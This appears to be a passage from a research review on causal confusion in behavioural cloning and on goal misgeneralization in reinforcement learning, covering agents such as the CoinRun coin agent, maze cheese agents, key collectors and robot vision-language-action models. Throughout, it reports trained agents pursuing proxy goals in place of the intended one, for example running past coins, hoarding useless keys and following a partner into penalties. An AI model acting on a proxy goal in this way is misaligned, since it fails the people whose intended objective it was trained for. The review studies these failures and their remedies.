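De Haan and colleagues tested in MountainCar whether a standard statistical method could identify the reasons for an expert's actions from recordings alone. The method checks whether a feature adds any information about the next action once the previous situation and action are known. On their own, the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the planted cue carried 0.654. Given the previous situation and action, these figures dropped to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so none of the three would count as a cause under this method. The expert acts on the car's current position, but that position follows from the previous situation and action, so it adds almost no information once they are known.

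Their remedy therefore relies on experiments, and it starts by training a single network to act under every possible hypothesis about which features cause the expert's actions. Each of the 2ⁿ hypotheses about *n* features is a row of *n* switches, on for features that are causes and off for the rest. For each training example, the procedure sets the switches at random, replaces the switched-off features with zeros, and gives the network both the remaining features and the switch settings. The network learns to predict the expert's action from these inputs. After training, turning off the brake light's switch produces a driver that has to base its actions on the road.

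One way to choose the right setting is to let the network act under different settings and record the total reward of each run. With 30 features there are more than a billion settings, too many to try, so de Haan and colleagues use linear regression to fit one weight per feature. Each weight estimates how much switching that feature on changes the total reward.

Suppose there are only two features, the pedestrian and the light. Runs earn 10 with the pedestrian alone, 2 with both, and 0 with the light alone or with neither. On average, switching on the pedestrian raises the total by 6 and switching on the light lowers it by 4, so the procedure keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. With more features, it tries promising settings more often as its estimates of the weights improve. Because each feature has a separate weight, the procedure can undervalue two features that help only in combination.

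The alternative to trial runs is to ask the expert. The procedure collects situations by running a mixture of the policies, picks those where the chosen action varies most between settings, and asks the expert for the right action in each. It then keeps the setting that best matches the answers. This requires an expert who is still available, whereas trial runs require a reward signal and a place where mistakes do little harm.

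Both approaches found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper. Trial runs closed most of the gap to the comparison group within tens of attempts. De Haan and colleagues also tried DAgger, a widely used method in which the expert labels the situations the imitator encounters. DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

The Atari games were harder because the input was an image of the screen, not a list of features. De Haan and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress each screen into 30 numbers, or 50 for UpNDown, hoping that each number would capture one aspect of the picture. The compression itself reduced the reward somewhat. In Pong and UpNDown, the trial-run method fully caught up with imitators that used the same compression but were never shown the digit. In Enduro, it improved substantially. In Pong, the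 researchers also checked what the method had discarded by replacing the supposedly irrelevant numbers with random values and redrawing the screen. The digit changed, but the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

Expert queries didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward. In Pong, for instance, a policy might agree with the expert on nearly every frame but not on the few that decide the point.

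The method also depends on having features that it can switch off separately. To show this, de Haan and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, so that each number became a mixture of causes and the previous action. After 30 trial runs, the method scored −137 with the original inputs and −145 with the mixed ones, where scores closer to zero are better. After 20 expert queries, the scores were −140 and −165. Once the previous action is spread over every input, no setting of the switches can remove it, which is a serious limitation for robots that see through cameras.

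### Copycat agents

An imitator can often learn what the expert just did from two successive camera frames, without a digit on the screen showing it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that many reported cases of causal confusion arise because the imitator has access to the expert's previous action, and point out that de Haan and colleagues' experiments all added that action to the imitator's input.

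Their example is a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes at every step until the light turns green, then presses the throttle at every step. A policy that always repeats the expert's last action makes only one mistake, when the light changes. In a recording of 100 steps, it would be about 99% accurate. On the road, it would never move off, because its own last action was always to brake. Wen and colleagues expect this copycat problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observations make past actions easy to recover.

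Wen and colleagues tested the idea on six simulated robot bodies. The imitators received joint positions but not velocities, so they needed at least two successive observations to infer how the body was moving. The researchers then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were more predictable than the experts' in all six tasks. The prediction error was about 3 times lower for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, 8 times lower for Hopper and 38 times lower for Humanoid. Imitators whose actions were more predictable, relative to the expert's, also tended to earn less reward. One walking robot kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell. Some of the HalfCheetah imitators never started moving.

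Predictability alone doesn't prove copying, because a robot lying on the floor is predictable too. Wen and colleagues also tried to recover the Hopper imitator's previous action, first from its current action alone and then from its current action and internal features together. The error was 5.00 thousandths without the internal features and 0.38 thousandths with them, so the network had retained a lot of information about the previous action that the current one didn't imply.

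To remove this surplus, they train a second network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal features, and adjust those features during training to make the second network fail. The second network also receives the current action, because otherwise training would remove all the information the two actions share, including what the imitator needs to choose correctly.

When Wen and colleagues used this technique alone in Hopper, the imitator's prediction error rose about tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948, but its reward more than doubled, from 293 to 683. This is the reverse of the telltale sign, and good evidence that the imitator had been relying on what they removed. Adding a general penalty on the amount of information in the features raised the reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. In Humanoid, the reward remained far below the expert's, at 671 compared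 with 4,963, and Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet with image inputs.

Their results also show that a policy can have this problem without the telltale sign. Seeing two observations instead of one improved reward in five of the six tasks, because a single observation doesn't show velocity, but it also encouraged copying. In the walking task, for instance, reward rose from 363 to 592 with the extra observation, and then to 1,296 with the full remedy. A developer who saw only the first increase would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

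### Have large robot models outgrown this?

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers start with a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations. In the tests so far, many of these models ignored the instruction when something in the picture had been correlated with the task in training. They might be expected to do better than small imitators because their training data is far more varied and the instruction tells them what to do.

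*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which nobody had deliberately planted a misleading cue. The researchers examined three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million robot episodes from many separate collections. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different collections with different-looking scenes. The researchers did not identify which visual detail was responsible.

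They argue that the pool is varied as a whole but fragmented. Each collection covers a narrow range of scenes and tasks, and the collections have little visual overlap. The scene can therefore predict the task across the pool even if the two are unrelated within every collection.

For two equally large collections that share no scenes and no tasks, they derive that the correlation between scene and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the total variety, in bits, of scenes and tasks within both collections. If each collection has one camera view and one task, *C* is 0 and the correlation is 1. If each has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, freely combined, *C* is 8 and the correlation falls to 1/3. The view still determines which collection an episode came from, but leaves four possible tasks. When the collections share some views or tasks, the upper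 limit on the correlation falls further.

Experiments in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, mostly supported this. Xing and colleagues trained policies on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own range of camera views and object positions, and then swapped the views. The policies relied less on the view when each set was more varied and the two sets were more similar.

More varied viewpoints did harm when each task was filmed from its own viewpoint. Going from two viewpoints to ten reduced one model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint to zero, because the extra viewpoints made the view an even better guide to the task.

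Xing and colleagues repeated the test on a physical arm with π0, a large pretrained model from the company Physical Intelligence. They trained it further on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. With the viewpoints swapped, π0 succeeded 20% of the time, and its shortcut score, which measures how much the viewpoint led it to do the wrong task, was 0.6. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0. Although these demonstrations never showed the original objects from the swapped viewpoints, they paired each viewpoint with more than one task, which was apparently enough to make the model use the instruction. Computer-generated images of each original scene from the other viewpoint helped less, raising success to 55% and lowering the shortcut score to 0.15.

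Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, show that the confusion depends on the model as well as the training data. They trained several models on the same two LIBERO tasks, where the robot had to pick up a bowl from one of two places, and gave each task its own camera view. They then swapped the views and recorded which bowl location the gripper was closer to when it first closed. When the views differed most, π0 followed the view in 99% of trials and its successor π0.5 in 100%. Neither ever completed the task in the instruction. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never followed the view.

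With swapped views, SmolVLA didn't pursue the wrong task, but it completed the instructed one in only 10% of trials, compared with 62% with the original views. This is closer to a capability failure, whereas the π0 models competently went to the wrong place. SmolVLA did follow misleading cues on a physical robot, where the colour of a cup and a blue towel in the background were both correlated with the task. It followed these cues rather than the instruction in 27.5% of the trials where the two conflicted.

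Replacing the vision-language network inside SmolVLA made it follow the view more often. One of the replacements had the best average benchmark score of the networks Gerigk and colleagues compared, but the resulting robot policy was still prone to the shortcut. To see where the difference arose, they blocked information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. In the three models they examined this way, information from the image pushed the planned action towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this, but in the models more prone to the shortcut, the correction was weak or went the wrong way.

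Their remedy, task scrubbing, resembles the one for copycats. An extra classifier learns to identify the task from the image features, while training keeps changing those features to make the classifier fail. This makes the image an unstable guide to the task, so the instruction is more dependable. With swapped views, task scrubbing raised π0's success rate from 0% to 48% and cut its shortcut rate from 99% to 0%, while success on the original combinations hardly fell. Results for π0.5 were mixed. In one of three training runs, the model still followed the view about 90% of the time, and average success on the original combinations fell from 66% to 45%.

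Even where scrubbing worked, a simple classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features, although the policy relied on that information less. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the remedy for each model partly by its performance with mismatched cues, so a developer would need some mismatched examples to tune it. They also tested only pairs of tasks.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar view-swapping test in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. Their base model never completed the instructed task and had a shortcut score of 0.73. They then trained it to predict a summary of the next few moments, produced by a separate network that had learned to leave out viewpoint, lighting and similar details. Success rose to 58% and the shortcut score fell to 0.05. They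 had trained the separate network on the same movements under altered viewpoints and lighting, so people had decided in advance which differences shouldn't matter.

On a broader test of visual changes, Kim and colleagues' model averaged 69.1% success, against 57.7% for the best alternative. That alternative succeeded 95.3% of the time in ordinary conditions but only 10.4% after a change of camera. This drop shows that the alternative is fragile, but not necessarily that it is causally confused, since the robot may have been unable to locate objects from the new angle. Only a test in which the robot could competently do the wrong thing, such as the one with swapped views, can distinguish between these explanations.

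So size and pretraining have not removed the problem, at least in the models these researchers could test. Most of the experiments created a perfect correlation in a small set of demonstrations and then broke it. They show that large models can become causally confused, but not how often this happens in ordinary use to models with broader training.

### A bookshelf, a background and a misleading diagnosis

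The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. In *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to take a book off a shelf. If the book stood alone, it could pull it out horizontally. If another book lay on top, it had to pull vertically so that the top book didn't fall. The background had nothing to do with it, but the 120 demonstrations were uneven:

| Demonstrations | Situation | Background | Correct pull |
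|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Book alone | White | Horizontal |
| 20 | Book on top | White | Vertical |
| 40 | Book on top | Dark | Vertical |

Looking for a second book gives the right answer in all 120 cases, while going by the background gives it in 100. But the robot often pulled horizontally when it saw a white background, even with a book on top, and succeeded in only 11 of 25 trials. Hermann and colleagues had found that image classifiers sometimes rely on a conspicuous cue instead of a more reliable one, and a background that fills much of the picture could have the same advantage here. The robot used a policy for a single task, not a vision-language-action model.

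Agia and colleagues dealt with it by removing demonstrations. Their method estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the robot's actions in a set of trial runs. It raises a demonstration's score for contributing to successful runs and lowers it for contributing to failures. In the bookshelf task, the method attributed failures mainly to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. After retraining on a more balanced selection, the robot succeeded in 84% of trials.

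A rival method trained a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones and used it to judge the demonstrations. The failures happened when there was a book on top, so the classifier appears to have made the same kind of error as the robot, mistaking the stacked book, which only accompanied the failures, for their cause. Removing demonstrations with stacked books would have strengthened the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls.

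### Recording what the expert attended to

Another approach is to collect evidence of the expert's reasons during the demonstration. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving, using an eye tracker to record where each person looked. During training, they penalised the network when it responded most strongly to parts of the image other than those the person had looked at. The trained policy doesn't need the eye tracker.

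In the ordinary games, scores were on average 13.0% higher than with plain behavioural cloning. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues added the previous action to the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done, the average gain was 27.1%. We would expect a larger gain in the altered games if gaze helps with causal confusion in particular, since players had no reason to look at the added symbol.

The gains varied a lot between games. In Q\*bert, the added symbol cut the cloned policy's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze training raised it to 5,840. Gaze training made almost no difference in two other games. In simulated driving, the improvement was about 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. The abstract's figure of 179% for Atari compares GABRIL's improvement with that of other methods, so it doesn't mean scores nearly tripled.

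Where people look doesn't always show what they are basing their actions on, because drivers glance at dashboards and people get distracted. Gaze also can't separate a cause from a spurious feature in the same place. For example, a driver watching the car ahead is looking at the right object, but successive images of that car may also reveal whether the driver has been braking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed for the copycat problem.

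Suppose someone teaches a robot to make coffee, and the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot could learn to reach for the cup or for the place next to the bowl, because both fit every demonstration equally well. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the demonstrator stick small printed markers on the objects that matter and describe the task aloud, for example by saying "pick up the cup".

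The robot then learns in two phases. In the first, software hides everything in the image except the marked or mentioned objects, and the robot learns to act on what remains. Part of its internal representation must also encode the markers' positions. In the second phase, another network learns to produce the same representation from the complete image, so that the robot can later work without markers or commentary. Dai and colleagues report that robots trained this way did better than those trained with several existing methods, especially in new situations. People needed less than 15 seconds to attach the markers.

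In the second phase, the new network could still work out the cup's position from the bowl if the bowl is beside the cup in every complete image. Telling the robot which object matters specifies what it should represent, but doesn't determine which visual evidence it uses to find that object.

### What changes when the learner acts for reward

These experiments concern what an expert's actions depended on. A robot that goes to the wrong bowl because of the camera view has learned the wrong basis for the demonstrator's movements. It has not attributed reward to the view, because behavioural cloning uses no reward. Where reward does appear, researchers use it to measure performance or to choose among policies already trained to imitate the expert.

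A reward-trained agent might not make the same mistakes. If it braked only when the brake light was on, it would crash during training and lose reward, so training would discourage the habit. De Haan and colleagues found some evidence for this with generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the imitator acts for itself during training and earns reward for behavior that is hard to tell from the expert's. Its results did not differ significantly whether or not its input included the previous action. However, the method took about 1,500 attempts to do well in Hopper and never beat chance on the Atari games.

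Acting in the environment would not have corrected the coin agent, because running to the wall earned the full reward in every training level. Imitation experiments show that networks readily mistake the causes of an expert's action, but they don't test whether an agent mistakes the source of its own reward. Testing that requires training an agent on reward and then moving the object that provides it.

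## Experiments that move or swap the rewarded object

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin beside the end wall. The agent saw the pixels of one frame at a time and had no memory of earlier frames. For the test, they put the coin in a random place the agent could reach.

The agent generally ran past the coin, still jumping over obstacles and dodging enemies. Moving the coin didn't impair these skills, because everything the agent needs for running and jumping looked the same as before. Other changes do impair them. When Langosco and colleagues altered the picture's contrast, for example, they saw a capability failure, meaning the agent could no longer play competently.

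### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores coins will still collect some of them, because many lie on or near the route to the end. If such an agent would collect 40% of the coins, a trained agent that also collects 40% has shown no sign of seeking them, although a reader who saw only the success rate might think it often does.

Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often the agent would hit a coin that it couldn't see. Their agent missed visible coins less often than this baseline predicts, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level. Seeing a coin thus seems to have had some effect, and it slightly exaggerates to say that the agent ignored the coin. Shah and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the same check on their CoinRun agent and found nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible, so that description is almost exact for their agent.

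### How much variety is enough

The terrain differed in every level the original agent trained on, so the agent learned to handle new terrain. But the coin's position never varied, so nothing taught the agent that the purpose of crossing the terrain was to reach the coin. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. They also counted how often each agent died or got stuck, because an agent that had merely become worse at reaching the end would otherwise have looked like an improvement.

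Placing the coin randomly in 2% of attempts still gives the agents a lot of experience with it. If an attempt lasts 200 steps, 200 million steps make a million attempts, 20,000 of them with a randomly placed coin. In the two-weight model, the same share halved the wall's weight about every 690 attempts, so a million attempts would have removed practically all of the error. Shares above 2% still helped the real agents, so they must have improved less than the model did, perhaps because they ran past many of the coins that could have reduced their error.

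Shah and colleagues also varied the coin's position, using a different training algorithm and a network with a memory, and averaged their results over 10 training runs. With the coin always at the end of the level, they got the same failure as before. Agents trained on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% learned to collect coins throughout the level, including the first 80%, where they had never seen one.

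Agents trained in mazes needed much more variation. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent was a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region at that corner, using a larger region for each new agent, up to 16 squares wide. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But they still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner didn't reliably indicate the cheese's exact position even in much smaller regions.

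The layout of the two games may explain the difference. A CoinRun agent starts at the left and every coin is to its right, so "run right, and get the coin when it comes into view" works wherever the coin is. An agent could learn this rule from coins in the last 20% and apply it to all the others. The equivalent rule for the maze is "go to the top right, then look for the cheese", which does well in training but fails when the cheese is at the bottom left. If this is correct, the agents that passed Shah and colleagues' test may still have had the habit of running right and simply added a response to coins. The test couldn't have detected this habit, because no coin was ever behind the agent.

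Correcting a proxy goal depends on more than the number of unusual training levels. A level corrects the goal only if the agent loses reward there by following the proxy, and it loses very little when the cheese is two squares from the corner. Regret-based training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, automatically searches for levels where this loss is large.

### A yellow gem or a red line

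The experiments so far tested an object against a place. Langosco and colleagues also tested two visible features, color and shape, against each other. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

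This may not have been a mistake. The reward didn't specify whether the agent should look for yellow objects or for lines, and a designer who wanted yellow objects would be satisfied. The experiment does show that training led the agent to favor color over shape, although the reward fit both, and that the designer learned this only by testing.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found two problems with the obvious interpretation that the agent cared about colour more than shape. One was that the game shrinks each image from 512 pixels a side to 64 before the agent sees it, so a square of the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half of the time and the gem about 20% of the time. In many trials, then, the agent could see only the gem, so it wasn't choosing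 between the two objects.

To remove this problem, they built a simpler maze, always five squares by five, with redrawn objects in pure colours and no dead ends. Training took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. They measured competence by how quickly an agent reached either object, which took about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They also had an agent walk to a yellow line in a maze that contained an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. An agent with a complete preference for one object should therefore reach it first in only about 80% of trials.

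The first agent chose the yellow gem over the red line, as in the original experiment, and so did most of the next 100. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line, but others still chose the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and, in this case, the training levels.

The other problem with the obvious reading is what "yellow" means to a network. A digital image consists of three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects look like this:

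| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and the reward does not favour one of them. An agent that uses the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. If the line is green, it can see both objects and may choose the line for its shape. An agent that uses the red grid does the reverse. The same agent can therefore seem to choose by colour in one test and by shape in another, depending on whether it can see the line.

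Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by giving agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both grids. Agents that favoured the green line over the red one also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

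That leaves much unexplained, and one result doesn't fit. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so only the red grid contained useful information. They then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem, both visible in that grid. Only the line had the shape the agents had been trained to reach, yet they split roughly evenly between the two. The researchers say they can't explain this.

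They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and looked for unusual cases. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. Each test used 1,000 mazes, so a strong preference is unlikely to be measurement error, though a search through so many agents and tests is bound to find some oddities. A developer who trained only one agent could not tell whether it was the unusual one.

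Brown and Young, whose agents also learned to find coloured shapes in mazes, found that shape usually had more influence than colour, the opposite of the original experiment's overall result. Crosses had the most influence of any feature and black the least. Their images were 128 pixels wide and their mazes only eight squares wide, so the shapes were much easier to make out. This can't fully explain the difference, because shapes were also visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes. The conflicting results are still a good reason not to say that reward-trained agents in general rely mainly on colour or mainly on shape.

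Each agent's choices were consistent, though. Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that none of the agents had trained on. They used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score, like a chess rating, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Training didn't require this consistency, since the agents had only ever had one goal at a time. An agent's earlier goals still influenced its choices even when the later goal shared no feature with them, so it might head for an object because of a reward it stopped receiving long ago.

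### Objects that used to be worth having

A wall in CoinRun never produces reward. Some objects help an agent earn reward, but only until it has enough of them, and the agent can misjudge how many are enough. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up one key, while picking up a key earns nothing.

In training there were twice as many chests as keys, for example six chests and three keys. Each key opened one more chest, so collecting every key was a good policy. The test reversed the ratio. With six keys and three chests, any key after the third was useless, but the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the row of collected keys displayed at the top of the screen, while a chest remained unopened.

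This is a less familiar kind of causal confusion. Keys were one of the causes of reward, and adding a key to a training maze would have raised the agent's score. The agent's mistake was to treat the value of a key as fixed when it depended on how many chests were left. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an attractive proxy partly because an agent comes across them more often than it opens chests. Shah and colleagues found similar behavior in a game where an agent kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters they protected it from.

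Whether the key collector's behavior counts as goal misgeneralization depends on how low its reward has to be. If it eventually opens every chest, the detour only delays its rewards. Rewards here lost 0.1% of their value with each step of delay, so a detour of 100 steps would reduce the value of the last chest by about 10%. The episodes in which it never opened the last chest are more serious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues require low reward for goal misgeneralization but never formally define "low". The lack of a threshold hardly matters for the coin agent, because it scores zero when it misses the coin.

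### Following a partner into penalties

The agent that followed its partner to coloured spheres in the wrong order did far worse than an agent moving at random, which leaves no such doubt. It is also one of the few examples not designed to fail. Another team had built it to learn from others, and Shah and colleagues examined what it had learned. They tested it in simulated areas 32 metres square, with five spheres and 100 episodes for each kind of partner.

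During training, the expert partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the partner while it could, remember the order of the spheres, and carry on alone. Its reward depended only on its own visits to the spheres, but following the partner was an easy way to find the right order.

The agent had the information it needed to correct itself. Its observations included its most recent reward, so it could see the penalty for each wrong sphere. An ideal agent would have noticed the first penalty, stopped following and worked out the order by trial and error.

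During training, a penalty changes the network's weights. Afterwards the weights are fixed and the penalty is only an input, which the agent will respond to only if training taught it to. This agent had little occasion to learn what to do when following its partner led to a penalty, because the partner had always been right in training. According to Shah and colleagues, the team that built the agent suggests training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns when to follow.

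The training procedure may have added to the problem because it included an exercise in predicting the partner's position, which probably made that position easy for the rest of the network to use. Hermann and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers suggest this matters, since networks often rely on whatever is easiest to extract. Shah and colleagues did not test the exercise's effect separately.

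### What the critic values and what the actor does

All these results come from watching where agents go, but in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. They fed it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

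This is more extreme than the even split the two-weight model gives for equal signals. The wall may have had a much stronger signal, or may often have been in view when the coin wasn't, but these measurements don't show which.

Langosco and colleagues also calculated how sensitive the critic's estimate was to each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This is weaker evidence than the results of removing the coin, because pixel-sensitivity maps can be hard to interpret. Saws that kill the agent, for example, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. The researchers therefore considered the size of each area's effect but not its direction, and concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin.

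If the actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to seek what the critic rates highly, it should stay at the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor ran through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The actor and critic shared most of their visual processing but came to depend on different things because they had different tasks. The critic only guides the actor's training and doesn't choose moves. It had to predict reward from the picture, and the wall was a good predictor. In the training levels, moving right was nearly always an improvement for the actor, and no level continued beyond the coin, so nothing taught it to stop.

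The two-weight model therefore describes the critic better than the actor. A researcher who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall, which it never did.

Critics don't always make this kind of mistake. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. They took recorded situations in which the agent couldn't make a pickaxe from what it was carrying, added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe by hand, and compared the critic's estimates for the four combinations. The critic's estimate was highest when both were present in 95.61% of situations, compared with the 25% expected from ranking the four at random.

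So this critic had learned more than that diamonds go with reward. This is probably because Crafter creates a new map for every episode, and an agent often finds diamonds before it has the right tool. It therefore sees diamonds without getting the reward, whereas nothing in the CoinRun training levels separated the coin from the reward. The Crafter agent had also trained 50 times as long and received a list of the objects on the map instead of pixels, so variety may not be the only reason.

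The same critic also used the agent's inventory to estimate how much reward was left, though the two are only correlated. Each achievement in Crafter, such as making a pickaxe, gives its main reward only once, and an agent carrying more items has usually collected more of these rewards already. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late scenes, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes for 89.1% of the pairs. Relying on the inventory works well in ordinary play. But an agent that received a pickaxe as a gift could still earn the reward for making one, and this critic would probably underestimate what was left.

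### A maze network with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues wrote that their maze agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* gives a more complicated account of a related agent, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five region, not always in the corner.

The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In these mazes, the routes to the two split, and the cheese was outside the region where it had appeared in training. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Versions trained with the cheese in the corner square, or in a two-by-two region, did not pursue cheese outside the top right region. Training with a slightly larger region produced an agent that pursued the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

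Whether the agent pursued the cheese or the corner was partly predictable. It was more likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was close to the corner, or close to the point where the two routes split. A simple statistical model using three such distances was right in 82.4% of mazes about whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, ignoring walls. This distance shouldn't matter to an agent that has to walk around the walls, so its predictive value suggests that seeing the cheese nearby drew the agent towards it. The evidence is modest, because dropping this distance reduced the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

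About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, the high numbers appeared where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their contents with values recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

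The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing one of 32,768 numbers. When they raised one value in one of the 11 channels, the agent often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, just as the agent was less likely to go to real cheese there. Moving the real cheese was more effective than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also carry information about its location.

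A further check gave a weaker result. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, replacing the contents of the 11 channels changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. The authors had expected a larger difference. Most squares in a maze offer no real choice of route, which would reduce the average effect. Still, the channels clearly do something besides recording the position of the cheese.

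These channels could represent the agent's desire for cheese or its record of where the cheese is. The experiment can't separate the two, because changing a record of the location would also send the agent to the wrong place. The more important finding for causal confusion is that the network had a usable signal for the cheese's position even in the mazes where the agent went to the corner. The agent went there because the network gave that signal too little weight, not because it failed to detect the cheese.

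### Did the coin agent learn a wrong goal or a direction?

There are at least three accounts of what the CoinRun actor learned, and the tests bear on them differently:

| Test | If it seeks the coin | If it seeks the wall | If it moves right | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the middle of the level | Goes to the coin | Runs past | Runs past | Generally ran past |
| Permeable end wall | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall or comes back | Runs through | Ran through all 114 times |

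Moving the coin rules out the intended goal of reaching it, but doesn't show whether the agent is heading for the wall or simply moving right. Only the test with a permeable wall separates these two explanations, and its result favours moving right. In a 2021 post about the same experiments, Koch, Langosco and colleagues had already suggested that the agent had learned a simple rule about its actions ("move right") and not what anything on the screen meant.

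This test may not distinguish an agent that seeks the wall from one that moves right. The training levels ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so it never had to learn to stay anywhere, and even an agent that seeks the wall might keep running after reaching it. A better test would put a tall wall to the agent's left and open ground to its right. Only an agent that seeks walls should then turn around.

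A learned direction is a much less likely explanation in the maze. The 2021 post put the corner-seeking mouse in the same category as the coin agent, but Langosco and colleagues later described it as having learned a location, which seems the better description. The route to the top right corner of a maze often includes steps left or down, so an agent that only pressed "up" and "right" would keep getting stuck, whereas the mouse found its way around the walls.

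"Move right" can still count as a goal in the sense that Langosco and colleagues use, because the agent behaves as if it were rewarded for distance travelled to the right and overcomes obstacles to keep going. But the actor isn't attributing reward to the wrong object, since no object on the screen explains where it goes. The critic in CoinRun did make that mistake. Among the actors, the key collector and the agent that followed its partner are clearer examples of it.

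The difference affects what a designer should expect in new levels. A wall built near the start could lure a wall-seeking agent off course, whereas an agent that moves right would climb over the wall or get stuck against it. If the level ended in a pit instead of a wall, a wall-seeking agent would have no particular reason to go there. An agent that moves right would head towards the pit, and its safety would depend on whether it had separately learned to avoid pits.

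## Altered Atari games and agents that are given objects

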